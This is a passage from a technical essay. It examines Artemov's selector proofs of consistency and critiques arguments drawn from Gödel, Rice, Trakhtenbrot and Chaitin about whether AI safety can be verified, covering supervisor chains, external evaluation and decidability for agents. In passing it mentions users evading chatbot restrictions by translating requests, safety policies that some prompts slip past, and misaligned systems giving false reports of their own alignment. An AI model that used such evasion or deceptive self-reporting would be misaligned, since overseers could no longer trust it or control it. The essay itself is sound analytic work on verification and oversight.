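Artemov agrees that the trivial selector meets the formal definition but denies that it proves consistency, since it would produce a proof of C(x) even if C(x) were false. He requires a consistency proof to be "contentual" as well, meaning it must give a genuine mathematical reason why the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2020), he admits that he has no clean formal criterion for this, but points out that logicians have no formal criterion for rejecting Rosser's consistency sentence either.

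Gadsby showed that a compact selector proof of the series would yield a proof of Con(PA). The simple selector is therefore non-compact too, so compactness does not provide the criterion.

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a stricter definition. For a derivation d in T, the selector has to list the finitely many axioms that d uses, produce a proof in T that these axioms are consistent, and deduce that d does not end in 0 = 1. A selector that examines only d fails this test because the consistency of the listed axioms concerns infinitely many possible derivations. Grobner shows that every extension of PA has a selector that meets the stricter definition, and so do the standard set theory ZF and its extensions.

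But Grobner's definition does not require T to be consistent. Let T again be PA with the axiom 0 = 1, and let d be the one-line derivation consisting of this axiom. T proves that 0 = 1 is true, because it is an axiom, and that 0 = 1 is not true, because PA refutes it. The usual argument, that true axioms have only true consequences, then gives a proof in T that the axiom 0 = 1 is consistent, and so that d does not end in 0 = 1. Since d does end in 0 = 1, the stricter selector has produced a proof of a false sentence, as the less strict one would.

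Artemov can correctly reply that the mathematical argument fails here because it relies on a false axiom, but we recognise the failure only because we already know that 0 = 1 is false. If the axioms of T contained a contradiction that nobody had noticed, we could still verify every step of the selector proof. Artemov grants in his 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust T.

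This undermines two of Artemov's claims about verification. *Provability of Consistency*, his later survey of this work, describes the selector proof as a finite certificate, so that we can trust a theory's consistency by checking one object. But PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom has a certificate of the same form, and a reliable checker would accept it. The 2024 paper also considers a proof in PA that all numbers have some property a program can check. To infer that each particular number has the property, we have to assume that PA is consistent, and Artemov suggests that we can now drop this assumption. The same reasoning would let us drop it for an inconsistent theory, which proves that all numbers have the property even when some do not.

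### What selector proofs can establish

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on whether the series is the right way to express consistency. Gadsby's results nevertheless show how little a selector proof of it establishes. Let F(x) be a formula that a program can check for each x. Then T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when a weak base theory, which does the verifying, proves

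Con(T) → for all x, F(x).

In one direction, suppose that every F(x) has a proof in T and that T is consistent. If some F(x) were false, T would also refute it by calculation and so be inconsistent. Every F(x) is therefore true. In the other direction, the simple selector finds a proof of every F(x). If F(x) is true, a calculation proves it. If F(x) is false, T is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including F(x).

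When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T", the formula becomes the tautology Con(T) → Con(T). This is why every theory with enough arithmetic has a selector proof of its own consistency.

The result is more informative when the series concerns another theory W. PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when the base theory proves that if PA is consistent, so is W. W cannot be PA + Con(PA), because then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019. Some theories stronger than PA do qualify, such as PA with an axiom for its "slow consistency", a weaker statement than Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. Adding a second layer does not help, since any series with a selector proof that it has a selector proof already has an ordinary selector proof.

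Selector proofs establish more when no program can check the instances in advance. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, but it cannot prove the single sentence that covers all of them.

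Gadsby notes that PA does have a selector proof. Each starting number needs induction only up to some point in the ordering that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, and PA can justify induction up to any such point. Covering all starting numbers at once requires induction over the whole ordering. A selector that simply runs each sequence to the end would not work here, because PA cannot prove that every run finishes.

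Gadsby also measures exactly how much selector proofs add, using infinite proofs in which F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on together justify "for all x, F(x)". Such a proof is a tree, and its height is measured along Gentzen's ordering, which has length ε₀. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify an infinite proof of that sentence with some fixed height below ε₀. The series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a selector proof in PA exactly when PA can verify an infinite proof of "for all x, F(x)" with height at most ε₀.

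### The claim about self-verifying AI

In the lecture slides *Two Models of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) states that PA can certify the consistency of every derivation it will ever perform, and that this removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI and theorem provers. According to the survey, the remaining problems for safe AI are engineering, alignment and formal verification. The survey also presents the result as undercutting J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds surpass any consistent machine because no such machine can establish its own consistency.

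If a system has already carried out a derivation, we can read the last line to see whether it is 0 = 1, so we don't need a selector proof. A guarantee would be useful for derivations that nobody has carried out yet, but PA cannot use its selector proof to prove that none of them ends in 0 = 1.

The proof also does not help an agent approve a successor. Selector proofs add no theorems to T, so the agent in the valve example still faces the same obstacle.

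## Published arguments that no AI can certify itself

Artemov uses PA's reasoning about itself to argue that no logical barrier prevents AI from verifying itself, but most writers who apply such theorems to AI conclude the opposite. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, writing that a program that could always tell whether an AI system would harm people would also solve the halting problem. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) conclude from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

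These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. Many of the arguments below fail because they rest on conflating the two.

### One finite machine and all finite machines

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues from Rice's theorem and Gödel's first theorem that narrow AI can work within decidable theories, such as that of the real numbers, but a general AI must be able to express arithmetic and is therefore unverifiable. This does not follow, because a system's ability to express arithmetic does not by itself prevent us from proving what we need to know about it. For example, a program that checks proofs in PA expresses plenty of arithmetic, yet PA can easily prove that the program never deletes a file.

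An obvious objection to any argument from Rice's theorem is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of things with some relations between them, such as "y comes immediately after x". Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, provided the language has at least one relation between two things. The proof turns machines into sentences:

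1. For any machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. It states how moments and tape cells are ordered, what the tape contains at the start, how each step changes it, and that M eventually halts.
2. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure.
3. So M never halts exactly when the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure.
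4. A program that listed all such truths would therefore eventually confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts. No program can do this.

In the application to AI, a structure stands for a hardware configuration and a sentence for a safety requirement. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can certify any one fixed finite structure, but concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. The search may also take too long, as it would for chess, which has about 10^44 positions. In the worst case, checking a single finite system is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If such problems have no fast solution, as most experts believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

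The argument about cost is sound, but the argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem is weaker. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every requirement, but some requirements are easy to prove for machines of every size. Developers also rarely need a certificate that covers all machines. Gumbau Mezquita thinks they do, because an AI may modify itself into a new configuration. But on a computer with fixed memory, the program's code is part of the memory, so rewriting the code only moves the computer from one of its possible states to another. A search of all the states it can reach therefore covers every later version of the program. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the AI can acquire hardware without limit.

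### AI built to halt

Melo and colleagues agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They prove it with a program that, like D, does the opposite of the verdict about it. They conclude that developers should build AI from parts and operations already proved safe.

The argument requires a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, we can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but checking it this way is impractical. With L = 300, less than 38 bytes of text, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

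Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts, so the combined system never gives an output that the judge rejects. They acknowledge that the difficulty is then to write the judge. They also describe how users can get around a model's restrictions by translating a request into a form the model accepts and translating the answer back.

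Loops can destroy the guarantee. A language model halts after a limited number of words, but an agent that calls the model again and again may never stop. One remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another is to reward the agent by the formula

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and the cost C(t) of running for time t eventually exceeds every possible reward. The counter works whatever the agent's goals are. The formula works only if the agent really maximises U, and whether an AI pursues the goal its designers specified is the very problem that the proposal was meant to solve.

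Halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable, despite the title of Melo and colleagues' paper. Rice showed that safety on every input can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. The inputs must be limited too, as they are for the network. Melo and colleagues also concede that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, and call decidability "a desirable starting point".

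Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty from the single machine to the class of all machines. But someone who builds one system from proven parts does not need a method for judging all the others. The objection about the amount of computation required is stronger, but it applies to exhaustive search, which a filter or a short proof avoids.

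### Self-modification and chains of supervisors

To extend the argument to AI that rewrites itself, Gumbau Mezquita considers a computable rule that turns each program into its next version, and makes three assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- The program that never halts on any input is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

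The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The first assumption makes the property extensional, and the other two ensure that some programs have it and others lack it.

The theorem is correct, but a corollary drawn from it is not. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. The paper's own example of a suitable rule is a counterexample. In that example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the next version copies the current program's behaviour on input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. So the next version is never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is right. No algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe.

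For some other rules, the corollary holds. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. Suppose also that each program's next version runs the current program on input 1 and then outputs 0. The next version is safe exactly when the current program halts on input 1, which no algorithm can decide for all safe programs.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, and so is no longer general. This doesn't follow either. Suppose a program is safe if it always halts and never outputs 1, and each version adds 1 to the output of the one before. A program that always outputs 0 is safe but its next version is not, so the rule satisfies the assumptions. If the first version always outputs 2, the later ones output 3, 4, 5 and so on. Each version computes a different function, yet a short proof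 by induction shows that they are all safe.

One could reply that a system this simple was never general. Gumbau Mezquita uses "general" only for systems that can modify themselves without restriction, and accepts that a system limited to a few permitted changes may escape the theorem. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a system could keep changing while adopting only new versions with a proof of safety, much as the Gödel machine requires a proof of improvement.

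Another theorem concerns AI systems that supervise each other. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the AI it checks, and must therefore be a self-modifying general AI too. Adding a second supervisor to check the first leaves the second unchecked, so every finite chain ends with an uncertified supervisor. This would be a serious problem for proposals in which AI systems help people oversee more capable ones. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and it can be much less capable than the system it checks. Lean's kernel, for example, is a fixed program that could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but could not find one.

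The argument against weaker supervisors assumes that they learn about a program only by observing its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. For any such set, some program behaves well on all of those inputs and badly on another. Gumbau Mezquita calls this a diagonal argument in the tradition of Cantor and Turing, but it involves no self-application and needs only one untested input. It is a good reason not to treat passed tests as proof of safety, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code. Such a verifier can tell from the single line "always output 2" what a program does on every input.

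Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and concludes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer in advance.

### What Spivack's machine-checked proof establishes

Spivack argues that no sufficiently expressive system has a total internal procedure that correctly certifies a nontrivial extensional property, and supports this with a proof checked in Lean. Spivack, in *One Theorem Behind Gödel, Turing, Kleene, Tarski, and Löb*, describes the formal setting, which has objects, codes, and an operation called run that combines two codes into an object. The only axiom is that every function F from codes to objects has a code r such that

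run(r, c) is equivalent to F(c), for every code c.

This is the representation hypothesis for a table whose rows and columns are codes, with equivalence in place of equality. The proof that every F has a fixed point is Lawvere's argument for a single row. The result about certifiers then follows the same way Rice's theorem does.

If "every function" is meant literally, the theorem is vacuous, because it applies only to systems with no nontrivial extensional properties. In classical mathematics, every property has a function that returns the right answer in each case, even if no program can compute it, and the theorem would rule out that function too. Lawvere's hypothesis has the same problem for sets, where a complete table requires B to have only one element.

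The later papers that Spivack summarises in *Research Abstracts* avoid this by restricting the functions to a class, such as the computable ones. The theorem about self-certification then requires that the class contain, for every certifier in it, the function that reverses the certifier's verdicts, and that the functions in the class have fixed points. Spivack notes that total self-certifiers can exist when the fixed-point premise fails.

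Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from the premises. Spivack's phrase "zero custom axioms" means that the proof adds no axioms to Lean's own, but the theorem still has the premises as conditions. Lean has not checked that any actual AI system satisfies them, or that alignment is a property of what a program computes. In the abstract of a related paper, Spivack makes a similar distinction and calls the physical and philosophical readings "interpretive bridges".

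Some of these conclusions do not follow from the theorem. Spivack infers that an AI's report of its own alignment is not evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system could produce the same report. But such a report would be some evidence, though not proof, if aligned systems made it more often than misaligned ones. Spivack also writes that the barrier becomes tighter as AI becomes more capable, but the theorem has no measure of tightness.

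### Whether external evaluation is necessary

Spivack then claims that diverse external evaluation is "structurally necessary". The theorem behind this concerns a finite list of statements and a group of verifiers. Each verifier correctly certifies some of the statements and abstains on the rest, and the group never certifies a statement on which all its members abstain. If one verifier covers statements 1 and 2 and another covers 2 and 3, together they can cover all three. Two verifiers that both cover only 1 and 2 cover no more together than either does alone.

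This is true, but it is not a diagonal argument, and it does not distinguish internal from external verifiers. Two different checks inside the same AI system could also cover more than either does alone. A single verifier may cover more statements if it has more time, so diversity is not the only way to improve.

External verifiers also face the original barrier, since D can run any verifier, wherever it comes from. In Spivack's *Research Abstracts*, the barrier returns when the whole group of evaluators counts as one system, and *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* extends it to AI systems that judge other AI systems of the same type. These results are hard to reconcile with the statement in Spivack's original essay that the theorem does not constrain external verification.

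In the same essay, Spivack denies that the theorem makes AI safety impossible, and expects external verification and formal proofs of limited properties to be productive. There are also good practical reasons for outside evaluation that do not depend on the theorem. For example, an independent evaluator is less likely to share the system's mistakes.

### Lawvere's theorem without its hypothesis

In *Representational Incompleteness*, Spivack also presents a theorem as "strictly more general" than Lawvere's because it does not assume a cartesian closed category. Let s be a table with rows and columns labelled by a type A and entries in a type B, and let f be a map from B to B with no fixed point. The theorem is that the function sending a to f(s(a)(a)) is never a row of s.

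It is Lawvere's corollary applied to types. Pair types serve as the products and function types as the exponentials. The table s is a function from A to the type of functions from A to B. Lawvere also dropped the assumption of exponentials in his 1969 paper, and Roberts later weakened the assumptions about products.

Spivack describes the missing function as the self-model's own diagonal and infers that AI systems can never be fully interpretable. But the missing function is the diagonal after f has changed every entry. The unchanged diagonal may well be a row, as in the table that illustrated Lawvere's proof, where the diagonal 0, 1, 2 was the same as row 0.

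The essay also misstates Lawvere's theorem. It says that in a cartesian closed category, if an object has a point, then every map from that object to itself has a fixed point. This is false, because the map that swaps 0 and 1 on the set {0, 1} has no fixed point. This version leaves out the representation hypothesis, which Spivack includes in *The Theorem Behind the Twist*.

Alpay and Alakkad (2025) base an argument on the same omission in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*. They state that if any map from X to X^X exists, then every map from X to itself has a fixed point. But a map from X to X^X always exists, since we can send every element of X to the identity function. This is true even for X = {0, 1}, where the map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point.

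They later add surjectivity but apply it to a map from the one-element object 1 to X^X. Such a map picks out a single function from X to X, so it can be surjective only if X has no other functions to itself, which excludes every set with two or more elements. Their proof sketch then assumes that the chosen function has a fixed point, which is close to what they need to prove.

Alpay and Alakkad conclude that whenever an institution discloses information and people respond, some state of affairs is stable under this process. But suppose a city announces which of two roads is busy, and all the drivers then take the other one. Their response makes either announcement false, so neither state is stable. The paper does soundly support a narrower claim. If a policy never discloses less when more is known, then the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it has a stable state of disclosure. The theorem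 requires the policy to preserve order in this way, which the drivers' response does not do.

Another of their theorems is meant to show that no consistent theory has a predicate for "transparently disclosed" that is both sound and total. They define total to mean that each sentence is either disclosed or not, which is true of any predicate in classical logic. A policy that discloses nothing therefore satisfies both conditions. If the policy must also disclose every truth, the predicate becomes a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem does rule out.

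### Harmful prompts and the length of programs

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that every safety policy for a chatbot has prompts that evade it. Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem and considers, for a fixed number n and each prompt x that the policy blocks, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

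1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose that a checker of proofs can verify the statement for some x. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that x.
3. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. When n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
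4. The program then outputs x even though every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements.

The argument is valid if a program can recognise the blocked prompts and the checker accepts only true statements. But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The policy already blocks every prompt used in the proof. The theorem applies even to a policy that blocks every prompt and so cannot be evaded.

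Vassilev's version for real chatbots, which accept only prompts of limited length, has a further problem. When n is large enough, a program that contains x and prints it has fewer than n bits, so the statement is false for every x. In this case the proof shows only that the checker does not verify a false statement, but the theorem says there is a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

The paper's practical advice, that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies, does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt. The ambiguity of language is a better reason to expect some attacks to succeed. A request to show "how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words alone may not reveal which.

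### A limit of cost

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves a different kind of limit. Companies often give an AI system a list of written principles, and Young asks how hard it is to check that the principles have a consistent interpretation. In one example, each of three terms has two possible meanings:

| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
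| helpful | do what users request | serve users' best interests |
| honest | state no falsehoods | also correct misconceptions |
| privacy | share no data externally | record no conversations |

Two constraints leave five of the eight combinations. Doing what users request requires a record of the conversation, so it is incompatible with recording nothing. Correcting misconceptions may go against a user's request, so it requires "helpful" to mean serving the user's best interests.

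With n terms there are 2^n combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. Checking a proposed combination is fast, but if P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no algorithm can always find a satisfying one quickly as n grows. The proof takes a standard problem, 3-SAT, and turns each true-or-false variable into an ambiguous term and each logical clause into a constraint.

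The statement to verify refers to itself, since it asserts that its own terms have a consistent interpretation. But the argument does not use diagonalization, and deciding whether the statement is true is the same task as solving the constraints. An exhaustive search always finds the answer, and an outside verifier needs as much computation as the AI does.

Young offers the rule of thumb that an AI which responds quickly to complex principles cannot have verified them completely. This is too strong for short lists, because 20 terms have only about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Young answers the objection that typical cases may be easy by arguing that attackers look for the hard ones. Young also recommends writing principles as chains of simple "if this, then that" rules, which can be checked quickly.

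Consistency also doesn't guarantee correct understanding. In the example, five interpretations are consistent, but the people who wrote the principles may have meant only one. Young conjectures that it is even harder to verify that all consistent interpretations agree on the important terms.

### Networks and agents

Which of these limits apply to a language model depends on what we count as the system. The network itself is finite. It takes a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) as input and performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 full-length inputs. Checking every input would answer any precisely defined question about the network's outputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

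No one could carry out this search, and shortcuts have limits too. Young cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs where such a network behaves linearly, instead of one input at a time.

An agent is a network in a loop with tools that let it write notes to a file, read them back later, and run programs. If its storage can grow without limit, it can carry out any computation, and questions about what it will ever do are undecidable in general. If its storage is fixed, it has finitely many states, and a search can in principle cover them all. The table shows whether a program could always decide if such a system ever takes a forbidden action, given an exact description of the system and its possible inputs.

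| Systems to judge | Decidable? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| a network with a limited context | yes | cost, NP-hard even for simple networks |
| agents with limits on steps and on the length of inputs | yes | cost |
| agents with fixed storage but no limit on steps | yes | cost, PSPACE-hard in the worst case |
| agents whose storage can grow without limit | no | Rice's theorem and the program D |

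Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies to the different question of whether a safety requirement holds for finite machines of every size. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem does not rule out a proof in the decidable cases, because Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation, though the proof may be far too long to write down. His second incompleteness theorem matters if a proof of safety must also show that the theory it uses is consistent.

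An agent with tools can also act like D, even with fixed storage, provided it has enough computing resources to run the verifier. It could not run an exhaustive search through its own states, but it might be able to run the quick tests that developers use in practice.

Developers partly choose which row of the table an agent belongs to. A counter like the one Melo and colleagues propose, combined with a storage limit, keeps the agent finite but stops some long tasks before they finish. The limit has to cover everywhere the agent can save data or start a program, including other people's computers.
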